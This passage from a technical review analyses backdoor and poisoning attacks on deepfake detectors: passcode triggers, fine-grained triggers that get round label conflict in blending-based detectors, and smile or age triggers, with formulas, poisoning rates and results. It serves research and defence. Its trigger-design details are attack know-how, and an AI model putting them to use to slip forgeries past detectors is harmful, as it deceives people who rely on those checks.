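| F3Net | 98.21 | 97.68 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| SRM | 97.93 | 90.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 6.40 |
| NPR | 96.47 | 97.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FG | 98.30 | 97.53 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 4.40 |

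Poisoning changed accuracy on unmarked images by at most 1.6 percentage points, and five of the eight detectors became slightly more accurate. The wrong passcodes provide a kind of control that Bad-Deepfake lacks. They come from the same generator and leave similarly faint patterns, yet the detectors almost never passed fakes marked with them, so the backdoor responds to the specific passcode. The control is imperfect because the detectors had trained on thousands of fakes with such patterns and may have learned to resist them. DenseNet still passed 8.53% of fakes with new wrong passcodes.

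Yuan and colleagues argue that someone who obtains the generator still can't make working triggers without the passcode. There are about $10^{30}$ possible passcodes, too many to try them all. But $L_{rec}$ trains the generator to make passcodes readable. A defender with the generator could train a new decoder on its output, run it over the suspect dataset, and look for a passcode that occurs only on real faces. Yuan and colleagues did not test this. They found that the trigger survives several standard defences but not strong blurring.

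To see how much $L_{sup}$ contributes, they also trained a generator without it and attacked the four general-purpose networks.

| How the generator was trained | ASR on ResNet | ASR on EfficientNet | ASR on MobileNet | ASR on DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without $L_{sup}$ | 86.97 | 86.92 | 83.64 | 84.14 |
| With EfficientNet as $F$ | 91.91 | 93.59 | 90.99 | 91.02 |
| With ResNet as $F$ | 96.62 | 97.72 | 96.62 | 96.01 |

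On average, $L_{sup}$ added about 6 percentage points with EfficientNet as $F$ and 11 with ResNet. The ResNet-based attack does better in this ablation than in the main results. When ResNet is also the target, it reaches 96.62%, almost 6 points higher. Yuan and colleagues report the same figure in their comparison with rival attacks, which have no passcodes, so the ablation may have left out the fakes marked with other passcodes.

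The gain from $L_{sup}$ may also have two causes. If the generator was trained on fakes as well as real faces, $L_{sup}$ would have trained it to produce patterns that make $F$ classify fakes as real. Those patterns could then fool other detectors directly, as adversarial examples do, in addition to activating the backdoor.

Even without $L_{sup}$, the attack reached about 85% with 1,000 marked real faces, whereas Turner and colleagues' plain clean-label attack mostly failed with 1,250 marked images. The difference in task may partly explain this. A bird has distinctive features, while a genuine face differs from a good fake mainly in lacking forgery traces, so the model has fewer features other than the trigger to learn from.

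### How many images the passcode attack alters

Yuan and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 5%, which counts only the faces marked with the correct passcode (10% of the real faces). Counting every altered image, including those marked with other passcodes, gives a much higher rate.

| Attack | Faces with the correct passcode | Faces with other passcodes | Altered share of all 20,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
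| Clean-label | 1,000 real | 5,000 fake | 30% |
| Dirty-label, if "half" means half of all real faces | 1,000 real | 5,000 real | 30% |
| Dirty-label, if "half" means half of the remaining real faces | 1,000 real | 4,500 real | 27.5% |

Yuan and colleagues first describe the additional images in the dirty-label attack as half of the real faces, but elsewhere as a share of the real faces left after removing the poisoned ones. The attack therefore has two possible totals.

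Fewer additional images might be enough. Yuan and colleagues varied the share of these images from 20% to 70% of the class, and wrong passcodes were ineffective at every share they tested. At 20%, the attacker would still alter 14% or 15% of the dataset, about three times the stated rate.

The 5% figure fairly counts the images that plant the backdoor, since the other altered images keep their true labels and only make the backdoor selective. But an attacker must be able to alter both groups, which a supplier could do but someone who contributes a few photographs could not. The additional images also give a defender many more chances to notice something odd, which is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' own requirement that a stealthy attack have a low poisoning rate.

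### Which way the dirty-label attack was aimed

Yuan and colleagues wanted fakes to pass as real, and their overview drawing shows a fake with the correct trigger receiving the label "real". The clean-label experiment fits this aim because the marked training faces are real and labeled "real". Its ASR of 90% to 98% is therefore the share of triggered fakes that passed as real.

Their description of the dirty-label experiment doesn't fit an attack meant to get fakes past the detector. They write that they poisoned 10% of the real images and labeled them fake, which would teach the detector to reject genuine faces that carry the trigger. The ASR of 98.84% to 100% would then be the share of genuine faces wrongly rejected, not the share of fakes that got through.

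The rest of the paper does not settle the question. The formal definition of the attack allows either class to be the target, and the near-zero ASRs for wrong passcodes would be expected in either direction. Yuan and colleagues refer to a supplement only for the settings of the rival attacks, and the conference's page for the paper does not list one.

One result favours the literal reading. When detectors trained on FaceForensics++ classified DFDC faces, the dirty-label attack had an average ASR of 87%, against 95% for the clean-label attack, although dirty labels normally make an attack stronger. Cao and Gong found that detectors tend to call unfamiliar faces real. That tendency would make it easier to pass fakes as real and harder to get genuine faces rejected, so a gap like this would be expected if the two experiments ran in opposite directions. The evidence is weak, however, because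 only the clean-label generator was trained with $L_{sup}$, which could also explain the difference.

The dirty-label figures are therefore best read as a measure of how often genuine faces are rejected, and the clean-label figures as evidence that fakes can pass. A dirty-label attack designed to pass fakes would probably work too, since Cao and Gong's poisoned detector passed every fake with their chessboard grid. An attack that makes the detector reject genuine faces could help someone discredit an authentic recording, if they could add the trigger before the recording reached the detector.

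## Why detectors that make their own fakes are harder to poison

In a clean-label attack on a deepfake-artifact detector, only real faces carry the trigger, so nothing in the training set contradicts the link between the trigger and the label "real". A blending-artifact detector makes its fakes from those same real faces, so a fake made from a face with the trigger usually carries the trigger too. The detector is then trained on the same trigger with both labels, "real" and "fake", which Liang and colleagues call the backdoor label conflict.

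### One trigger under both labels

The conflict is easiest to follow in SBI. The attacker adds a trigger to a genuine photograph and contributes it to the dataset. The training software blends two copies of the photograph, both with the trigger, and labels the result "fake", then uses the background copy as the matching real example. Shiohara and Yamasaki put each real image and its blended fake into the same batch, so the trigger appears with opposite labels in the same training step.

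For the poisoned images, the loss therefore has two parts:

$$L_p=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N^p}\sum_{k=1}^{N^p}\ell\big(f(\hat{x}_k),\text{real}\big)}_{L_{pr}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N^p}\sum_{k=1}^{N^p}\ell\big(f(T(\hat{x}_k,\hat{x}_k')),\text{fake}\big)}_{L_{pf}}$$

Here $N^p$ is the number of poisoned images, $\hat{x}_k$ is a real face with the trigger, and $T$ blends that face with $\hat{x}_k'$, which in SBI is a copy of the same face. Reducing $L_{pr}$ teaches the detector to associate the trigger with "real", while reducing $L_{pf}$ teaches it to associate whatever remains of the trigger after blending with "fake".

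The whole trigger survives outside the mask, where the fake has the same pixels as the real example. Inside the mask, the fake shows a shifted copy of the real example. In about half of the fakes, this copy is partly transparent (25%, 50% or 75% opaque), so some of the unshifted trigger shows through.

The invented detector from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that each poisoned face yields one real example with $t=1$ and one fake with $t=r$, where $r$ is the share of the trigger that the detector still recognises after blending. The weight $w$ stops changing when the upward and downward pushes are equal:

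$$1-p_{\text{real}}=r\,p_{\text{fake}}$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{fake}}$ are the probabilities of "real" that the detector gives to the real example and to the fake.

| Share of the trigger left in the training fake | Final weight $w$ | Probability of "real" for a new fake with the full trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 2.22 | 0.56 |

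The attack has no effect if the whole trigger survives in the training fakes. The attacker doesn't have to remove every trace of it, but in this example, leaving even a quarter of the trigger keeps most triggered fakes from passing as real.

Face X-ray blends two different people, so the conflict is less direct. In *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection*, the software takes the inserted face from another video and draws the mask around the landmarks of the background face. If the background photograph is poisoned, the inserted face covers most of a trigger in its facial region, so the trigger reaches that region of a fake mainly when the inserted face is poisoned. If the software chooses all faces about equally often, the trigger is still labelled "fake" about as often as "real". Liang and colleagues' formula treats both faces as poisoned, which is right for SBI but only an approximation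 for Face X-ray, because with a tenth of the videos poisoned, about nine in ten poisoned backgrounds would receive a clean face.

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, showed that contradictory labels can weaken even a strong cue, although they were not studying backdoors. They trained a detector on 720 real and 2,880 fake samples from FaceForensics++, then added 720 self-blended images. When they labelled these images "fake", the mean AUC over 15 test datasets rose from 89.3% to 91.1%. When they labelled them "real", it fell to 82.8%, because the same blending seams appeared under both labels. A blending-artifact detector's own training weakens an attacker's trigger in the same way, by making it appear under both labels.

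### A pattern that changes when it moves

The attack in Poisoned Forgery Face is designed to keep $L_{pf}$ from cancelling $L_{pr}$. If the trigger looks very different in the fake than in the real example, the detector can link the original pattern to "real" and the altered one to "fake" without contradiction.

Ideally, the attacker would choose a pattern $\delta$ that changes as much as possible under everything the software does to the inserted copy, including colour changes, compression and shifting. Some of these steps are not differentiable, so an optimiser cannot work backwards through them. Liang and colleagues kept only the shift, which is easy to handle mathematically and is one of the steps that create the seam. They also dropped the mask and the face itself from the formula. This leaves

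$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{m,n}\,\big\|\delta-S_{m,n}(\delta)\big\|_1$$

where $S_{m,n}$ shifts the pattern by $m$ pixels vertically and $n$ horizontally, $\mathbb{E}_{m,n}$ averages over the possible shifts, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of all the pixels. The formula measures how much the pattern differs, on average, from a shifted copy of itself.

They then replaced the average over many shifts with a single filter. Let the shifts run from $-v$ to $v$ in each direction, so that there are $q=(2v+1)^2$ of them, including no shift at all. Then

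$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{m,n}\big\|\delta-S_{m,n}(\delta)\big\|_1\ \ge\ \frac{1}{q}\Big\|\sum_{m,n}\big(\delta-S_{m,n}(\delta)\big)\Big\|_1=\frac{1}{q}\Big\|q\,\delta-\sum_{m,n}S_{m,n}(\delta)\Big\|_1=\frac{1}{q}\big\|K(v)\otimes\delta\big\|_1$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the pattern and computes a weighted sum at each pixel. The kernel $K(v)$ has $q-1$ at its centre and $-1$ everywhere else. The factor $1/q$ does not depend on the pattern, so the attacker can ignore it and maximise $\|K(v)\otimes\delta\|_1$.

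Liang and colleagues' derivation shows only that this objective is a lower bound on the original one, although they call the two equivalent. The new objective adds the differences before taking the absolute value, so differences with opposite signs cancel. For vertical stripes one pixel wide with the repeating values 0, 1, 0 and −1, the average change per pixel over shifts of up to one pixel is 0.67, but the convolution gives only 0.33, because the neighbours 1 and −1 cancel at every column with the value 0.

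Maximising the bound is still useful because the true change is never smaller than the bound. But the best pattern for the convolution may not be the best for the original objective. The two objectives agree exactly for patterns containing only 1 and −1, because all the non-zero differences at a given pixel then have the same sign.

### Which patterns the kernel picks out

For shifts of up to one pixel, the kernel is

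$$K(1)=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&8&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

In a constant pattern where every pixel is 1, the centre contributes 8 and the eight neighbours contribute −8. The result is 0, as expected, because a uniform pattern looks the same after any shift. In a checkerboard of 1s and −1s, a pixel of 1 has four neighbours of −1 at its sides and four of 1 at its corners. The neighbours add up to zero, so the result is 8. At a pixel of −1 the result is −8, so the magnitude is 8 everywhere.

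Other patterns also have high values, and sometimes one is better than the checkerboard. The table gives the average magnitude for four simple patterns and two kernel sizes. Values can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern | 3 × 3 kernel | 5 × 5 kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 24 |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 12 | 20 |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 6 | 30 |

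The objective therefore favours fine-grained patterns in general, though they can be slightly coarser with larger kernels. Liang and colleagues trained a generator network on the objective instead of choosing a pattern by hand, partly to produce triggers for faces of any size.

Older triggers work poorly for the same reason. SIG's stripes are broad waves. If a wave is 40 pixels long, a two-pixel shift changes it by at most 31% of its amplitude, so the trigger in the fake remains close to the original. A small patch outside the mask works even less well, because the blended fake contains an exact copy of it.

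### Confining the trigger to the face

Liang and colleagues add the trigger $\delta$ to a face $x$ according to

$$\hat{x}=x+\frac{a\,x}{255}\odot\delta\odot M$$

The mask $M$ confines the trigger to the region outlined by the facial landmarks. Any part of the trigger outside this region would appear unchanged under both labels, making the trigger more visible and adding to the conflict. $M$ only approximately matches the masks used by SBI and Face X-ray, which are deformed at random, so a particular fake may keep some of the original trigger near the edge of the face.

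The number $a$ sets the trigger's overall strength, and the factor $x/255$ scales it by the brightness of each pixel. A pixel with a brightness of 200 changes four times as much as one with a brightness of 50. This scaling is meant to make the trigger harder to see by matching it to the light and dark areas of the photograph.

### Results on three detectors

Liang and colleagues trained Xception, SBI and Face X-ray on FaceForensics++ and poisoned 10% of the videos. If they took this 10% from the 720 real training videos, as a clean-label attack requires, they altered 72 videos. Those 72 videos make up 10% of the data supplied to a blending-artifact detector, but only 2% of the videos supplied to Xception if it trained on all four forged versions of each real video.

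They compared their attack with five general-purpose ones using BD-AUC, the probability that the detector gives an ordinary fake a higher "fake" score than a fake with the trigger. BD-AUC therefore measures a change in ranking, not how many fakes pass as real. The table gives the results on FaceForensics++ in per cent.

| Attack | Xception | SBI | Face X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 62.30 | 48.47 | 48.12 |
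| Blended | 99.73 | 68.13 | 72.10 |
| ISSBA | 88.82 | 51.07 | 57.57 |
| SIG | 99.64 | 61.18 | 60.33 |
| Label-consistent | 99.97 | 61.59 | 58.27 |
| Poisoned Forgery Face | 99.65 | 84.52 | 79.82 |

Four of the six attacks exceed 99% on Xception. Every attack is weaker on the blending-artifact detectors, and BadNets has no effect on them. The label conflict predicts this pattern, but the comparison isn't a perfect test because the three detectors also differ in their networks and training procedures. A cleaner test would train one network twice, once on supplied fakes and once on blended ones.

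Poisoned Forgery Face beats the best rival's BD-AUC by 16.39 percentage points on SBI and by 7.72 on Face X-ray. In their abstract, Liang and colleagues describe the 16.39 points as an improvement in attack success rate, which is a different measure. They also tested FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequency components. It reached 94.51% on Xception, 65.54% on SBI and 47.26% on Face X-ray.

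The poisoned detectors still worked on ordinary images. SBI's AUC fell by 0.26 percentage points and Face X-ray's by 1.20, while Xception's rose very slightly.

The backdoor also worked on fakes from other datasets. The next table shows results for detectors trained on poisoned FaceForensics++ videos and tested on Celeb-DF and DeepFakeDetection (DFD), Google's collection of fakes of consenting actors.

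| Detector | Test set | Poisoned Forgery Face | Best of the five rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBI | Celeb-DF | 97.38 | 87.43 (Blended) |
| SBI | DFD | 79.58 | 66.33 (label-consistent) |
| Face X-ray | Celeb-DF | 98.96 | 95.69 (Blended) |
| Face X-ray | DFD | 98.55 | 95.98 (Blended) |

Poisoned Forgery Face still comes first, but on Face X-ray its lead shrinks to about three points. Some of the older attacks are also much stronger on Celeb-DF and DFD than on FaceForensics++, though not in every test. On Face X-ray, Blended rises from 72.10% to more than 95% on both datasets, even though the poisoned detector is the same. On SBI, Blended rises from 68.13% to 87.43% on Celeb-DF but falls to 59.90% on DFD. The label conflict therefore protects these detectors better in some tests than in others.

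One possible reason is that some triggers make unfamiliar fakes look more real even without the backdoor, for example by covering the seam with a pattern. Liang and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues with Bad-Deepfake, don't report how the triggers affect a cleanly trained detector, so it is unclear how much of any figure in these tables comes from the poisoning.

### Whether the shift or the fine grain matters

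The theory doesn't fully match the network, because the objective compares patterns pixel by pixel, while a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. A filter that responds to a fine grid may respond just as strongly when the grid moves by one pixel. The detector could then recognise the trigger in the blended fake even though hardly any pixels match.

Resizing may also explain this. SBI stretches or shrinks the inserted copy before blending it, which tends to blur very fine patterns but leaves broad ones almost intact. A fine-grained trigger would then be weaker in the fake than in the real example, which would also reduce the conflict. Liang and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two effects.

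Their kernel-size test gives some indication. They trained generators with six kernel sizes and used each to attack SBI.

| Kernel size | BD-AUC on FaceForensics++ | BD-AUC on DFD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 77.48 | 66.13 |
| 5 × 5 | 84.52 | 79.58 |
| 7 × 7 | 83.82 | 73.98 |
| 9 × 9 | 81.96 | 72.69 |
| 11 × 11 | 78.10 | 68.81 |
| 13 × 13 | 77.69 | 69.93 |

On Celeb-DF, all six results lie between 95.90% and 98.25%. Liang and colleagues think the middle sizes do best because SBI shifts faces only a little, so a large kernel prepares the trigger for shifts that rarely happen. But on FaceForensics++, the choice of kernel changes the result by only about seven points, and even the worst kernel beats Blended by more than nine points. Having a fine-grained trigger at all seems to matter more than matching the exact range of shifts. Each setting has only one result, so small differences between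 neighbouring sizes may be chance.

Networks can also learn fine patterns easily when there is no label conflict. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern that stands out most from ordinary photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They measured the contrast between each pixel and its four side neighbours and proved that a one-pixel checkerboard maximises it. A different pattern scores highest with the 3 × 3 kernel because that kernel also counts the corner neighbours, which have the same value as the centre in a checkerboard.

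Yang and colleagues' clean-label attack altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and had an attack success rate of 95.72%. A cleanly trained network gave the attacker's label to at most 5.20% of images with the same trigger. On celebrity photographs sorted by make-up, smile and open mouth, altering 20 of 162,770 images raised the success rate to 100%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a grid stands out especially clearly against smooth, aligned faces. They did not attack a forgery detector, but their results raise the possibility that Poisoned Forgery Face succeeds on SBI simply because its trigger is easy to learn.

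A comparison by Yuan and colleagues counts against that explanation. They tested Poisoned Forgery Face and several rivals on four detectors trained on supplied fakes, where no label conflict arises. Poisoned Forgery Face had an average ASR of 92.05%, below Blended (95.98%) and SIG (92.97%). If its trigger were easier to learn in all circumstances, it should have led here too. Its advantage appears only when the detector makes its own fakes, which suggests that the advantage comes mainly from reducing the conflict. The evidence is indirect, since Yuan and colleagues used a different poisoning rate and measure of success.

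### Strength against visibility

A stronger trigger is easier for the detector to learn but also more visible to people. Liang and colleagues varied the trigger strength $a$ on SBI and measured image damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original.

| Scaling | Strength $a$ | BD-AUC (%) | PSNR (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By brightness | 0.03 | 67.02 | 39.56 |
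| By brightness | 0.05 | 84.52 | 35.19 |
| By brightness | 0.07 | 86.81 | 32.30 |
| By brightness | 0.10 | 92.61 | 29.22 |
| Uniform | 0.05 | 92.16 | 29.71 |

At its lowest strength, Poisoned Forgery Face scores slightly below Blended's 68.13%, though Blended alters the image far more, with a PSNR of 31.66. The fairest comparison is at a strength of 0.07, where the two attacks have almost the same PSNR and Poisoned Forgery Face leads by nearly 19 points. A more visible trigger therefore does not explain its advantage on SBI.

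The last two rows suggest that, by these measures, scaling by brightness does little more than weaken the trigger. A uniform trigger at 0.05 and a scaled one at 0.10 have nearly the same BD-AUC and PSNR. Scaling may still help hide the pattern from human viewers, since PSNR does not account for where in the picture a change is most noticeable. In their own test, Yuan and colleagues could see mesh grids in the faces that Poisoned Forgery Face produced.

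### Newer detectors with blended fakes

Training on blended fakes is still a leading method. Yermakov and colleagues trained their detector, BlenD, on 25,000 real faces and self-blended fakes generated from them. It had the best average AUC of the detectors they compared on 15 datasets from 2019 to 2025. The label conflict that arises in SBI should also arise in BlenD, but they did not test BlenD against poisoning.

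BlenD differs from SBI in ways that could affect a backdoor. It starts from a large pretrained image encoder, and training adjusts only about 106,000 of its 316 million weights, which may limit its ability to learn a new pattern. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard worked on three pretrained networks, with an ASR between 79% and 85%, but they retrained all of the weights. BlenD also resizes each face to 224 × 224 pixels. If the attacker adds the trigger to a larger photograph, resizing may destroy the fine detail that Poisoned Forgery Face depends on.

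SBI and Face X-ray are harder to poison because they make their training fakes from the same photographs that the attacker may have altered, not because they detect seams. Detectors that train on supplied fakes often detect seams too. Yermakov and colleagues replaced the fakes in nine test sets with self-blended images, which contain seams but no computer-generated face. Two recent detectors, GenD and ForAda, reached mean AUCs of 97.6% and 97.4% even though they had never trained on such images.

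That suggests a way to protect detectors trained on supplied fakes. Developers could add self-blended fakes made from every real face in the dataset, so that a trigger on any of those faces would also appear under "fake". When Yermakov and colleagues added self-blended images, mean AUC rose by 1.8 points, which indicates that this need not reduce accuracy, but they did not measure the effect on backdoors. Judging by the results on SBI, the added fakes would probably weaken a broad trigger such as SIG's much more than a fine-grained one.

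## Facial attributes as triggers

A natural trigger is a feature that could occur in an ordinary photograph, such as a broad smile. The attacks described so far overlay a pattern on a finished image, and someone who knows what to look for may find it. A forger who uses a smile as the trigger can generate a smiling face instead of adding a pattern afterward.

The use of facial attributes as triggers comes from face recognition, where Chen and colleagues used reading glasses. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used facial expressions instead of accessories, because border officers ask travellers to take off hats and glasses but rarely tell them how to move their faces. They falsely labelled photographs of smiling people as one chosen person. At a stated poisoning rate of 50%, a real smile triggered the backdoor in 90% of tests, though there were only ten test photographs.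 *FIDA* (2026) still uses attributes such as make-up and eyebrow shape against face recognition, on the grounds that cameras and compression tend to destroy fine patterns but leave large features intact.

### Two ways to build the trigger

Han and colleagues brought natural triggers to face-forgery detectors. Their attacker generates every poisoned face with StyleGAN, which turns a list of numbers, the latent code $w$, into a portrait $G(w)$. The trigger is a second list $t$, which changes the portrait in much the same way regardless of whose face it shows when added to the code. Each poisoned image is $G(w+t)$ with the false label "real".

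One way to find $t$ is to search for it:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_w\,\ell\big(f_{\text{sub}}(G(w+t)),\text{real}\big)$$

The attacker cannot see the target detector, so a different network trained on separate data, $f_{\text{sub}}$, serves as a substitute. The attacker searches for the change that makes the substitute most likely to classify generated faces as real. The attacker then rescales $t$, since a larger $t$ gives a stronger trigger but a worse picture. In practice, the resulting change roughens the skin, though nobody specified this effect in advance.

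The other way is to choose the attributes:

$$t=\beta_1\cdot\text{smile}+\beta_2\cdot\text{age}$$

An existing face-editing method supplies the "smile" and "age" directions. A positive $\beta_1$ widens the smile and a negative $\beta_2$ makes the face younger. The attacker needs only some knowledge of which attributes are rare in the training data, not a substitute detector.

### Why the attribute has to be rare

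Han and colleagues measured smiles by the mouth's share of the face area. In DFFD, the dataset they attacked, this share was below 2.5% for most faces, and the poisoned faces were among the few with a larger share. Faces estimated to be under 20 years old were also uncommon.

The invented detector from the earlier sections shows what rarity does for the attacker. Let $t=1$ now mean a broad smile. Poisoned fakes push the smile's weight up, but ordinary fakes that happen to smile have the correct label and push it down. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned fakes and $n_f$ the number of ordinary smiling ones, the two forces balance when

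$$n_p(1-p)=n_f\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_f}$$

where $p$ is the probability of "real" that the detector gives to a smiling fake. (Smiling real faces also push the weight up, but only slightly.) The table assumes 1,330 poisoned images and 24,000 ordinary fakes, about the numbers in Han and colleagues' main experiment. The shares of smiling fakes are made up.

| Ordinary fakes with the same broad smile | Their number | Probability of "real" for a smiling fake |
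| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 24 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 240 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 2,400 | 0.36 |

A common attribute would also lower benign accuracy, as any common trigger does. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) call a backdoor "semantic" if some unmodified inputs already contain its trigger. They require those inputs to be a small subset of all inputs, because the correct answers for them differ between the original task and the attacker's task.

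Combining two attributes makes the trigger rarer. If 5% of faces have a broad smile, 5% look under 20, and the two attributes are independent, 0.25% have both. The combination would be more common if faces that look under 20 were more likely than others in the dataset to have a broad smile.

### The fakes that keep their true label

The attacker also generates faces from the same latent codes without the trigger and adds them to the dataset with the correct label, "fake". When Han and colleagues left these out, the poisoned detector tended to classify all the attacker's generated faces as real, whether or not they were smiling.

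The poisoned faces share a smile, but they also share a generator and a processing routine. If the invented detector can recognise this common origin and gives it a weight $v$, each poisoned face raises $v$ as much as it raises the smile's weight $w$. To raise a poisoned face's log-odds of being real from −2 to 4, training adds 3 to each weight. An unsmiling fake of the same origin then has log-odds of 1, or a 73% probability of being real. The correctly labelled fakes lower $v$ again without changing $w$. Yuan and colleagues' fakes with wrong passcodes have the same effect.

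The attack is dirty-label because fakes must enter the training set labeled as real. An outsider might do this without changing any labels, by posting generated portraits as photographs on a site where developers collect genuine faces. But the unsmiling versions must end up among the fakes, so the attacker needs a way to add images to both the real and fake classes.

### Results

Han and colleagues took 60,000 images from DFFD, half real photographs and half StyleGAN and PGGAN portraits, and used four fifths for training. The detector was EfficientNet-B3, a general-purpose network, and the poisoning rate was 2.78%. They measured the attack success rate on 1,000 newly generated faces with the trigger, and also tested 1,000 of the attacker's faces without it.

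| Trigger | Benign accuracy | ASR | Attacker's untriggered fakes correctly caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean detector) | 99.99 | not given | 99.60 |
| Optimised (rough skin) | 99.99 | 97.10 | 99.20 |
| Broad smile | 99.91 | 97.70 | 99.40 |
| Broad smile and young face | 99.84 | 99.30 | 99.70 |

Benign accuracy fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, or about 18 more errors on 12,000 test images. Pixel triggers had slightly higher success rates at the same poisoning rate, with 100% for Blended, SIG and ISSBA and 98.40% for WaNet. *ConSeg* (2025), a study of attacks on image segmentation, attributes the low success rates of natural triggers to their weak signal. On this detector, their success rates were at most three percentage points below those of pixel triggers.

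Adding a second attribute helps more when the first is less extreme. With the smile at 60% of its original strength, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 86.3%, and making the faces younger as well raised it to 95.1%. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the weaker smile and StyleGAN's ordinary faces, which often smile a little. The same two triggers also worked on Xception and ResNet-34, with ASRs between 95.9% and 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 4.17%.

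It is less certain how much of this is due to poisoning. The optimised trigger, like Bad-Deepfake's, comes from a search for changes that fool a clean detector, and the results table does not give the trigger's ASR on a clean detector. Han and colleagues report that ASR rises with the poisoning rate, so poisoning contributes something. Rare attributes raise a similar doubt. According to *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025), detectors trained on demographically skewed data perform worse on under-represented groups, so some young faces might have passed without poisoning.

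All three detectors learned from fakes supplied in their training data. A blending-artifact detector should be much harder to attack this way because it makes its own fakes by blending real training images. Blending may move a smile by a few pixels but doesn't remove it, so nearly every smiling face labeled real would have a smiling counterpart labeled fake.

### The same attack with Stable Diffusion

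Stable Diffusion generates images from a written prompt, which it first converts into a list of numbers. Han and colleagues subtracted the list for "a photo of person" from the list for "a photo of person, smile" and used the difference as the smile direction. Stable Diffusion builds an image by removing noise in many steps. Adding the direction at every step sometimes changed the person's identity too, so they added it only in the later steps. They left out the optimised trigger because searching for it would have needed too much memory.

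When the training fakes included Stable Diffusion portraits and 3.99% of the data was poisoned, ASR was 96.5% for the smile and 96.6% for the smile with a young face. The second attribute added almost nothing, although it had been very useful with StyleGAN. Benign accuracy stayed above 99.8%. Han and colleagues also mention that some of the generated faces have abnormal teeth, a known weakness of Stable Diffusion. The detector may have learned the abnormal teeth along with the smile, in which case the trigger was only partly natural.

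### A smiling fake from another generator

If a forger unaware of the backdoor uses a different program to make a fake that happens to smile broadly, the fake may or may not pass as real. The broad smiles in the poisoned faces were all generated by StyleGAN using the same edit, so the detector could have learned either "broad smile" or "broad smile with StyleGAN's traces" as the trigger. Both fit the training data about equally well.

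Han and colleagues did not test this case, and their other results are only suggestive. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the verdict were brightest around the mouth, which fits either rule. Benign accuracy is more informative, because the smile attack caused only about ten additional errors on a test set that included thousands of ordinary fakes from two generators. Either hardly any of those fakes smiled broadly enough to activate the backdoor, or the detector could distinguish their smiles from the attacker's. The Stable Diffusion experiment doesn't help, because its poisoned images also came from Stable Diffusion. Sarkar and colleagues similarly left open whether, in face recognition, a real smile and one added by a phone filter are interchangeable as triggers.

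Cao and Gong found that fakes from an unfamiliar program often pass, so the pass rate of smiling fakes proves little by itself. A proper test would measure the pass rates of both smiling and unsmiling fakes on a clean detector and a poisoned one. Suppose the clean detector passes 40% of the new program's unsmiling fakes and 45% of its smiling ones, while the poisoned detector passes 42% and 90%. Smiling then adds 5 points on the clean detector and 48 on the poisoned one, so the backdoor's effect is the difference, 43 points.

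If a stranger's deepfake passes the detector because the face is smiling, it has activated the backdoor, even though its maker wasn't attacking the detector. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition requires only that the input contain the trigger, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes planted backdoors that work only for people who hold a secret key, unlike naturally occurring weaknesses, which anyone can exploit. A smile backdoor is planted but needs no key, which is a drawback for the attacker because other people's smiling fakes would also pass, and each could lead a developer to the backdoor.

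### A backdoor or a bias

A facial attribute can mislead a detector even without an attacker. For example, a developer might collect real faces from celebrity photographs, in which people smile for the camera, and fakes made from news broadcasts, in which they mostly don't. Hardly any fake in the dataset would have a broad smile, so the detector may learn that a broad smile means "real".

Real datasets have skews of this kind. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of AI Biases in Deepfake Detection*, Xu, Terhörst and colleagues labelled 47 attributes, including hair, skin and accessories, in five deepfake datasets and tested three detectors, including Xception. The datasets were strongly unbalanced, and some attributes tended to occur together. Certain attributes made a detector's error rate on fakes several times higher.

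An increase in a detector's miss rate from 2% to 8% on fakes with a particular facial attribute falls well short of a backdoor, because the detector still catches 92% of them. The attribute may not be the cause, since faces that share it may also have been forged with the same program or recorded with the same camera. Testing this requires changing only that attribute in a fake and checking whether the verdict changes.

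In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) say an accurate model has a backdoor vulnerability if one fixed kind of change makes it mislabel most of the affected images without altering what a person would call them. Their definition doesn't mention intent. They searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models and found 315 such vulnerabilities, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of test images to a single wrong class. They attribute these "natural backdoors" mainly to the composition of the datasets.

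Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the data alone cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the correct labels, which made the trained classifier more likely to label other animals "cat" when a hat was added. Pasting a tennis ball into an image also made a classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody had altered the training set. The tennis ball example is debatable, because the edited image does contain a tennis ball. Forgery detection is a clearer case, because a smile does not change whether a face is fake.

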